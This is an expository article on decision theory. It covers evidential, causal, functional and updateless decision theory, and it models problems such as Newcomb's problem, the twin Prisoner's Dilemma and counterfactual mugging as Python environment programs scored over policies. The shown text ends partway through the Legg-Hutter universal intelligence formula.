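# Modelling decision procedures as programs: formal frameworks, counterfactuals and the dispute over rational choice

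## What question about rational choice are program models meant to answer?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a company or a piece of software. The theory represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as utilities, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Most of the subject rests on the rule that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action.

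The probabilities an agent uses to compare actions have to vary with the action. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. Decision theorists have disagreed for half a century about which kind of variation counts. The disagreement matters wherever something in the world mirrors the agent's choice without being an effect of it, such as a prediction of the choice or a copy of the agent facing the same choice in another room.

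Program models are one response to a stalemate between two theories of rational choice. They replace the agent with a computer program and its situation with a second program that can run or read the agent's code, to see which agent programs get the highest payoff.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a formula that both theories can accept. In simplified notation it is

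EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. The theories differ on how to calculate P(o if a).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

On this reading, an action is good to the extent that learning one has taken it would be good news. The definition does not require a concept of causation, which its defenders consider an advantage.

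Causal decision theory (CDT) looks only at what the action would bring about. It has several formulations. In the one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the agent considers every hypothesis K about how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on its present action:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

The weights P(K) are the same for every action, so if an action is evidence for a good state of affairs, that does not count in its favour.

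*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the contrast between EDT and CDT through two ways of supposing something. If Germany in fact had nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using them, since we know he did not. If Germany had acquired them in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them, given what we know of his character. EDT relies on the first kind of supposition, which keeps our evidence and adjusts the story to fit, while CDT relies on the second. A common way to make the causal kind exact is to draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the arrows that lead into the agent's action, set the action by hand and trace the consequences forward. This operation is called an intervention.

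### Newcomb's problem

In most choices the two formulas agree. The standard case where they conflict comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined her and guessed what she will do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

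| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for either choice, and let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT the two options are worth

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- two boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

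Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At p = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which choice is better. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box, so let q be her probability that the million is already there, whatever she does. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and hence for every value of p.

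Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out both calculations and adds that p must be the agent's own probability that the predictor got *her* right, given everything she knows about herself, a condition people often leave unstated. Suppose the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. If she is one, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and then EDT also favours taking both. Nozick thought people would disagree only about predictors who are almost never wrong, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and many later writers have treated 90% accuracy as enough.

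### The twin and the smoker

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns the agent $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

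Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. Each prisoner is offered a thousand and will get a million only if the other prisoner turns the thousand down. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis held that the prediction can come before or after the choice, and that nobody has to think of it as a prediction, so long as the agent cannot influence it. The best way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch, and Lewis allowed that the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer". He also showed that EDT and CDT conflict once the estimated reliability of the replica, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For a thousand and a million the threshold is again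 0.5005, so even a fellow prisoner who is a poor replica may well be reliable enough.

The smoking lesion problem challenges EDT instead. It supposes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In the textbook's version, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the agent thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she does not. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining has 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her probability of cancer is a fixed number c whether or not she smokes, so smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10c and abstaining has −10c, and she should smoke. Most people find CDT's answer the sensible one here, since abstaining would only hide a symptom of the lesion. Defenders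 of EDT reply that such a lesion would influence her through a craving she can feel. Once she notices the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer, so EDT allows her to smoke.

### Why the dispute stalls

Both sides agree that one-boxers leave richer on average. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers think this should settle the argument. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had any choice about the million. It was not there when they chose, and taking only one box would have left them $1,000 poorer.

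Lewis then looked for common ground between one-boxers and two-boxers but found none. He wondered whether one-boxers must at least concede that a good enough predictor could arrange to reward irrational people. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for those about to make the choice that EDT condemns. If the agent believes him, making that choice becomes such good news that EDT no longer condemns it, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that "it's a standoff", because a one-boxer can consistently deny that predictors can knowingly enrich the irrational, while a two-boxer continues to affirm it.

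The two sides disagree because judging whether a choice was a mistake requires working out what the agent would have got by choosing otherwise, and they calculate this differently. An evidentialist compares the two-boxer with the people who took one box and concludes that she lost a fortune. A causalist holds the contents of her box fixed and concludes that she gained a thousand. More records of past payouts would not change either side's view, because they already agree about the records. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who takes one box and also smokes. They propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. FDT also needs an account of what would happen if the agent chose differently.

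*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a problem with conditioning on actions when both the agent and its world are deterministic. The agent will take exactly one action, so a full enough description of the world gives every other action probability zero. For those other actions, P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Intervening on a causal graph avoids this problem, but in the twin case it changes one twin's move and leaves the other's alone, even though the same deterministic process produces both moves and they cannot differ.

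### Putting programs in place of agents

A program is the plainest example of a deterministic agent, and using one removes much of the mystery from the thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, the environment can be a program that runs the agent's program once and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the output is "one box". It then runs the agent's program again to get the actual choice, and pays out. An agent program that outputs "one box" earns $1,000,000, and one that outputs "two boxes" earns $1,000. A causalist and an evidentialist who run the code will get the same two figures, because neither figure depends on how they interpret the word "if".

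Running two different programs in the same environment shows which does better there. It does not show what would have happened if one of them, with its code unchanged, had given a different output. It also does not show that the program that earned more is more rational, and a two-boxer will point out that there was more money in that program's box.

Economists were modelling players as machines well before anyone used the idea this way. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, trace one line of work to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 had finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states) play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Megiddo and Wigderson followed in 1986 with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. In the same year Ariel Rubinstein began another line by counting the number of states in a player's automaton against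 the player. Binmore (1988), in *Modeling Rational Players*, asked more broadly what it involves to treat rational players as computing machines.

Much of this literature is about how to choose when thinking is limited or reduces the payoff. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a player wins $2 for saying correctly whether a long number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to guess. If computation doesn't reduce her payoff, she should always work out the answer. If it does, she should decline when the number is long enough. Newcomb's problem raises a different issue, which is that someone else can run the player's reasoning.

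The version closest to the Newcomb debate comes from Wei Dai's 2009 online post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the origin of what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output string by considering the consequences of S returning Y rather than Z on input X. If S returns Y, any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of that program's run. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that calls S. The agent picks the output that makes the programs it cares about run the way it prefers. The scheme relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences, and Dai left open how that subroutine would work.

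### Programs, functions and proofs

Dai's post also considers a program that never calls S but calls S′, which is written differently and always gives the same outputs. Choosing an output for S also determines what happens in that case, because S and S′ are different programs, or texts, that compute the same function, or mapping from inputs to outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. Given 6,288 + 1,048, both show 7,336. The machines differ, and the programs inside them may too, but they compute the same function.

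Since a program is a text, another program can take it as input. The second program can run the text, as the predictor above does, or examine it without running it, for instance by checking whether the text matches its own code. For that check, the program needs its own code, which it can produce by a technique called quining. The programmer writes a template with a blank and stores a copy of the template as data. When the program runs, it puts the stored copy, inside quotation marks, into the blank. The result is the complete text of the program, including the stored data, and the program can use it like any other input. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use quining to let an agent's code and the code of its universe refer to each other, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein also worked.

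A program that runs another program may never finish, because the other program may never stop. If two agents each begin by running the other, neither will ever act. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the run will halt. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that applies the tester to its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "loops". The tester would be wrong about that program. Similar reasoning limits predictors, because an agent that can run its predictor to the end can always do the opposite of what it predicts. Any model that includes programs therefore needs a rule for runs that do not finish. Halpern and Pass give these runs a special output symbol.

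A program can also get information about another program by proving theorems about its code. The usual system for this is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. They cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if something is true of zero, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given number, then it is true of every number. Programs and the records of their runs are finite strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so "Program A outputs 1" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. If A does halt with output 1, that statement can be proved in Peano Arithmetic, because the record of the run supplies the steps of a proof. If A runs forever, there may be no proof that it does.

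Proofs are finite strings too, and a machine can check them line by line. So a program can search all possible proofs, shortest first, and act on what it finds. Proofs also have code numbers, so statements about what Peano Arithmetic proves can be written in Peano Arithmetic itself. Kurt Gödel used this in 1931 to show that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional of arithmetic, which differs from the "if" that evidentialists or causalists use. "If A outputs 'two boxes', then the payoff is zero" is true whenever A does not output "two boxes", whatever the payoff would have been. A deterministic program with one choice to make takes only one action, so any statement of this form about its other actions is true.

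## How is a decision problem written as a program?

The model consists of two programs. The agent's policy takes an observation and returns an action. The environment program, Env for short, takes a whole policy as its input and returns a number, the agent's utility. To state a decision problem is to write Env, and to solve it is to find

policy* = argmax Env(policy)

which means the policy for which Env returns the highest number. When there are only a few candidate policies, a solver can run Env on each of them and keep the best.

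The formula is ordinary maximisation over policies, with no conditional probability and no intervention. Any connection between the agent's choice and the rest of the world has to be written into the code of Env, usually by having Env run the policy, often more than once.

### Two problems run by hand

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma the agent observes nothing before choosing, so the policy takes no input. With the payoffs from the previous section, the environment is

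```
def twin(policy):
    mine = policy()
    hers = policy()
    payoff = 0
    if hers == "cooperate": payoff += 1_000_000
    if mine == "defect":    payoff += 1_000
    return payoff
```

If the policy always cooperates, the first two lines of the body set `mine` and `hers` to "cooperate", and the program returns 1,000,000. If the policy always defects, both variables are "defect" and the program returns 1,000, so cooperating is the better policy. A defector with a cooperating twin would get 1,001,000, but no deterministic policy produces that result, because both calls run the same code on the same input. For the same reason, the program needs no separate statement that the twins are correlated.

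A policy that randomises independently at each call could produce a different output from its twin. If it cooperates with probability q, its average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so randomising does not help here.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, which the previous section described in words, looks like this in code:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
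    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    action = policy()
    if action == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1_000
```

It returns 1,000,000 for the policy "one box" and 1,000 for "two boxes", as before. Lewis's claim that the two puzzles are the same is easy to check in this notation. If we rename `hers` as `prediction` and `mine` as `action`, and read "cooperate" as "one box", `twin` returns the same number as `newcomb` for every policy.

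### A predictor that makes mistakes

To make the predictor fallible, add two lines after the prediction:

```
    if random() < e:
        prediction = other_option(prediction)
```

The predictor now gets the policy wrong with probability e, so the solver has to compare averages over many runs. One-boxing averages 1,000,000(1 − e) and two-boxing averages 1,000 + 1,000,000e. One-boxing is ahead as long as e is below 0.4995, which is equivalent to the threshold for the predictor's accuracy under evidential decision theory (EDT). The same method applies to an imperfect twin. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will match the agent's move 90% of the time. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting averages 0.9 ×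 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

The two added lines assume something about how the predictor goes wrong. It examines this agent's policy, gets the right answer, and then slips at random. Neal's predictor, who asks only whether the contestant is a philosophy graduate student, needs a different line:

```
    prediction = guess_from(degree)
```

This line does not call the policy, so the contents of the opaque box are the same for every policy, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever they are. If the contestants' degrees and choices are correlated strongly enough, this predictor will also be right 90% of the time. Two environment programs can therefore produce the same record of correct and incorrect predictions but have different best policies.

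### The causal version

In a program, the intervention that causal decision theory (CDT) uses to compare actions is a line that overwrites a variable during the run:

```
def newcomb_cut(policy, choice):
    prediction = policy()
    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    action = policy()
    action = choice        # the intervention
    if action == "one box":
        return opaque
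    return opaque + 1_000
```

The environment now has two inputs, and the predictor has access to only one of them.

| | choice = one box | choice = two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| policy = one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| policy = two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

This is the payoff table from the previous section with its rows and columns swapped. In each row, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. The highest payoff comes from having a one-boxing policy and then taking both boxes.

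That could happen to a physical machine. Suppose a computer runs a one-boxing program. The predictor reads the program and fills the box, but at the moment of choice a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory and the computer takes both boxes. If the predictor couldn't have foreseen the ray, the computer ends up with $1,001,000. The line `action = choice` has the same effect as the ray. If agents can change their actions in ways that no predictor could have taken into account, then `newcomb_cut` is the right program and two-boxing is the right advice. But if the agent's deliberation is part of the policy that the predictor ran, the overwriting line doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

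A causalist can deny that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree only about which program describes the situation. A doctor who works out what would happen if a patient took a drug does not suppose that the patient's decision will have no cause. Similarly, a causalist can use an intervention to evaluate an action without believing that a stray particle will cause it.

Cosmic rays also cause trouble for EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and will take the best action only if a cosmic ray hits it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and should pay a lot to be reset, so the best action can look worse than the alternative. Comparing policies avoids this problem because the solver runs a different program for each candidate, so a different action doesn't imply that the agent was damaged.

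A reinforcement learning program, which adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, can end up making the causal comparison without being built to do so. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a result on this that Bell and colleagues published in 2021. Standard theory assumes that the environment stays the same whatever the learner's policy is, but Bell and colleagues let rewards depend on the policy itself, as Env does. They showed that learners which estimate a value for each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that the learner could not improve on by departing from it once the environment has responded to it. One-boxing is not ratifiable. If the predictor responds to the learner's general tendency, a learner that nearly always takes one box will find the million there on the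 rare occasions when it tries both, and its estimates will then favour taking both.

### Policies and observations

Most agents see something before they act, so the policy needs an input. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave the standard example of a problem in which this matters. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. As a program:

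```
def mugging(policy, coin):
    pays = (policy("tails") == "pay")
    if coin == "tails":
        return -100 if pays else 0
    return 10_000 if pays else 0
```

The solver averages over the two results of the toss. A policy that pays on tails is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and a policy that refuses is worth $0, so the best policy is to pay.

Now suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money. An agent that updates on this observation gives the heads run probability zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so it refuses. Nesov granted that paying seems absurd at this point, since the agent will never see the $10,000. If the agent had known of the game beforehand, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but in the story it learns of the game only after the toss.

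In ordinary problems it makes no difference whether an agent chooses a whole policy in advance or waits and chooses an act. Write π for the policy, x for an observation, P(x) for its probability and u(x, a) for the expected utility of doing a after seeing x. If the agent's response to x matters only in runs where it does see x, then

Env(π) = Σ P(x) × u(x, π(x))

When each response appears in only one term of the sum, an agent can maximise each term separately by waiting for x and then picking the best act. This does not work in counterfactual mugging, because π(tails) determines the payoff in both the heads run and the tails run.

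Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies does better where the two methods disagree. An agent that chooses policies can always adopt the policy an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. This comparison uses the average payoff calculated before the coin lands. Someone who thinks an agent should act on what it now knows will reply that, once the coin has landed tails, an agent that pays Omega only loses $100.

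A symmetric version of the game answers part of that reply. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. The agent is certain to gain $9,900 if it pays in both cases and nothing if it refuses in both. An updating agent still refuses each time, because once the coin has landed, it treats what it would have done on the other result as settled and sees the $100 as a pure loss.

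The best policy also depends on which environments the agent thought likely at the start. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. An agent that keeps its original probabilities makes the same calculation even after it meets Omega. Another commenter objected to this, seeing no reason to keep using the old probabilities after learning more.

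The policy can also determine what the agent observes. In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who can predict the agent builds a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that follows CDT pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing. This policy is best because its instruction for what to do after a release prevents the release.

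### Dai's updateless theory

Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the choice by an agent's original beliefs a general rule. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions of it formally. The agent cares about a list of programs. A history E specifies how each of them runs, and U(E) is the utility of their running that way. In the original version, UDT1, an agent that receives input X gives each possible output Y the value

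EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest value. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as in E if the agent's algorithm returns Y on input X. It comes from the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left open. The agent uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It does not discard the histories in which X never occurs, so in counterfactual mugging the heads run stays in the sum and the agent pays.

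Dai later found that choosing outputs one input at a time can fail. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both earn a prize only if one of them outputs A and the other B. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either letter, and if both copies reason alike they may well choose the same one. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

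EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at its input, then returns the output which that mapping assigns to the input. The mapping "A on 1, B on 2" wins the prize. This is policy selection, with M in place of a known environment program.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case with higher stakes. A thousand identical deterministic agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. If the agents cannot tell themselves apart, either all of them volunteer or none do, so the best policy is not to volunteer. But if each agent has a serial number, the policy "volunteer if your number is 1" is worth about $999,000 to an agent that does not yet know its number. A version of functional decision theory (FDT) that selects policies can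 find this one, but loops believes that a version that selects single acts would treat differently numbered agents as independent, so nobody would volunteer. There are a thousand equally good policies of this kind, one for each number, and the agents all need to break the tie in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares did not specify how an agent should do this.

Neither policy selection nor the refusal to update was entirely new. Soares and Fallenstein note that the philosopher David Gauthier argued for choosing among global policies in 1994, and that Christopher Meacham published a proposal similar to Dai's in 2010. They also show that policy selection needs a suitable account of what depends on the policy. In a second blackmail case, the researcher has already copied the agent's original code and uses the copy to make the prediction. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides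 whether to release the virus. An agent that selects policies but evaluates them causally still pays, because it treats the copy's behaviour as outside its influence. To refuse, it has to recognise that the copy will make the same choice it does.

### When the predictor runs different code

In `newcomb` and `twin` the agent's influence is easy to find, because the word `policy` marks every place where it enters. Nesov thought that marking those places was a mistake. He started from a model in which the environment takes no input, which Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had used for Newcomb's problem. Here 1 stands for one box and 2 for both:

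```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1_000_000
    return opaque + (1_000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Since `world` has no parameters, its code alone determines what it returns. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) argued against treating the two calls to `agent` as a hidden parameter, because each call could be replaced with the agent's code, and then no single element of `world` could count as what the agent controls.

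His next version changes the predictor:

```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1_000_000
    return opaque + (1_000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Like S′ in Dai's post, `agent2` always gives the same output as `agent`, though their code may look nothing alike. Someone who searches for the agent by name or by code will find it only in the last line. Varying the output there while holding `agent2` fixed makes taking two boxes appear to earn $1,000 more. The correct comparison is between $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, since the two programs cannot give different answers.

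In a third version the problem statement itself points to the wrong place:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1_000_000
    return opaque + (1_000 if action == 2 else 0)
```

`world3` is `world2` rewritten to take the agent's output as a parameter, `action`, so `world3(agent())` is equivalent to `world2()`. An agent that adjusts only this parameter will take both boxes, even though the program looks like a well-posed control problem, with an input to adjust and a result to maximise.

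Nesov called this "explicit dependence bias". He proposed filling in all the parameters, ignoring where they had been inserted, and working out from the finished code what depends on the agent's decision. Slepnev had suggested that the agent could do this by searching for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs. When a reader pointed out that for simple worlds one could replace every call to the agent with a constant and pick the best constant, Slepnev agreed that his method added little there. The method makes a difference when the world contains a program like `agent2`, because an agent that can prove `agent2` equivalent to itself will take both into account.

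Nesov's objection also applies to Env(policy). Suppose the modeller writes `agent2()` in the prediction line of `newcomb` and leaves `policy()` in the action line. `agent2` stays the same as the solver tries different policies. It matches the agent's actual policy but not the alternatives, so the solver recommends two boxes. The modeller can repair this by writing `predictor(policy)`, a program that takes the candidate policy's code and works out its output by any method. But to know that the repair is correct, the modeller must already believe that the predictor would have given a different answer if the policy had been different, which an equivalence between two fixed programs does not establish. Some doubt that any general method could supply this missing step. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that asking what else would change if a fixed computation had a different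 output is not a well-posed question.

### What the modeller decides in advance

The story of Newcomb's problem can be written as `newcomb`, as the version that guesses from a degree, or as `newcomb_cut`. The description "a predictor who is nearly always right" fits all three, but a solver returns one box for `newcomb`, while taking both boxes is better in the other two. The programmer's choice of where to write `policy()` therefore settles most of what evidentialists and causalists argue about before any code is run.

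Even when everyone agrees on Env, finding the best policy may be impractical or impossible. The set of possible policies is usually infinite, and even small finite problems can have too many policies to check one by one. An agent that sees ten yes-or-no signals before choosing between two actions can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. If the payoff depends on whether an arbitrary program ever halts, no algorithm can compute Env in every case.

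A policy that chooses its move by running the decision problem on itself causes an infinite regress. In `twin`, for example, that run calls the policy, which starts another run of `twin`, and no call ever returns. Randomised policies can break some of these loops, and so can reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs with access to the same device. The model also takes Env as given, but an agent in the real world would have to work out from experience which parts of its surroundings run something equivalent to its policy.

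## How can decision procedures be scored across different environments?

Two environment programs can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. If Newcomb's predictor runs the policy, one-boxing earns $999,000 more than two-boxing. If the predictor guesses from the contestant's degree, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Anyone who wants to say which does better overall has to choose a class of environments, a weight w for each of them, and a payoff measure that is the same for every procedure. The score is then

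Score(policy) = Σ w(Env) × Env(policy)

Suppose the contestant cannot tell which predictor she faces, and the one that runs her policy has weight w. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains 999,000w and loses 1,000(1 − w), so it scores higher whenever w exceeds 0.001. This holds even if only 2 predictors in every 1,000 run her policy and the other 998 look only at her degree.

A single environment is a poor test of a procedure, because a bad procedure can succeed by luck. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will keep answering yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who does so in round thirteen. A player who isn't intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may answer no and survive.

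A procedure's score depends on how payoffs are measured as well as how environments are weighted. If the score adds up dollars, one problem with millions at stake can outweigh a thousand problems with small prizes. Legg and Hutter avoid this by considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

### Environments that read the code

No program can come first in every environment. Take any program P and store its text in an environment:

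```
def punish(policy):
    if source(policy) == TEXT_OF_P:
        return 0
    return 1_000_000
```

In the environment built against a program P, P gets nothing and every other program gets a million, including a copy of P with a blank line added. This is a diagonal argument, because if we list all programs down the side of a table and the environments built against them along the top, in the same order, the zeros run down the diagonal.

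Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and reply that losing money in this way is weak evidence of how good a theory is for making decisions. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critical online essay, gives more everyday cases. Academic philosophers will make a person sad by thinking her silly for adopting functional decision theory (FDT), and a government could torture everyone who believes in it. In both cases she suffers for holding the theory, whatever she chooses.

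The usual repair is to consider only extensional problems, in which the payoff depends on what the program outputs and on nothing else about its code:

if π(x) = π′(x) for every observation x, then Env(π) = Env(π′)

An environment that only calls the policy and uses its answers meets this condition, so `newcomb` is extensional. An environment with a predictor that reads the code also meets it if the predictor always works out the correct output. `punish` does not meet it, because a blank line in the code changes the payoff.

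Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They count Newcomb's problem as fair, and have not managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival. They leave the formal definition of fairness open.

One difficulty is deciding which choices count as part of a dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a mind reader who pays a million to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By their standard this is unfair, since it rewards behaviour in a different dilemma. But a policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might receive, and "you are facing Newcomb's problem" could be one of them. If the modeller includes that observation, the mind reader's payment depends only on the policy's outputs, so the problem is extensional.

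The diagonal argument also has an extensional version, due to a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as drnickbone. Think of a decision theory as a program T that takes the text of a decision problem and returns an action, here "left" or "right". The problem built against T is

```
def evil(policy):
    if policy() == T(TEXT_OF_EVIL):
        return 1
    return 2
```

Quining gives the environment access to its own text. If T returns "left" on this problem, every program that outputs "left" gets 1 and every program that outputs "right" gets 2. T therefore scores lower than a program that always outputs "right", even though the payoff depends only on the output. If T returned "right" instead, "right" would get the lower payoff.

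The program that beats T does not reason any better than T does. It prints a fixed word, and its programmer happened to choose the right one. Still, the example shows that no theory is best on every extensional problem, so optimality theorems for agents that search for proofs have to be weaker than that.

### Payoffs for acts, policies and code

Extensional problems differ in how much of the policy affects the payoff. When the predictor looks only at a degree, only the agent's act matters. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that she would take one box on seeing the money there. As a program:

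```
def transparent(policy):
    full = (policy("full") == "one box")
    seen = "full" if full else "empty"
    million = 1_000_000 if full else 0
    if policy(seen) == "one box":
        return million
    return million + 1_000
```

There are four deterministic policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
| one box | two boxes | $1,000,000 |
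| two boxes | one box | $0 |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 |

An agent in front of a full box can see that both boxes together hold $1,001,000. No policy in the table earns that much, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never finds the box full. An agent that ranks acts by what they would pay, given what it sees, ends up in the last row. The link between act and payoff is even less direct in counterfactual mugging, where an agent is paid on heads for the answer it would have given on tails.

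Limiting the class to extensional problems still does not produce a ranking. One extensional environment can pay $1 for "left" and another $1 for "right". If the agent cannot tell which one it is in, the action that pays in the more heavily weighted environment scores higher.

### Weighting every computable environment

The most ambitious answer to the weighting problem comes from artificial intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted to define intelligence for any machine as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment whose responses follow computable probabilities. Since there are infinitely many of these, the weights cannot all be equal. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments:

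Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

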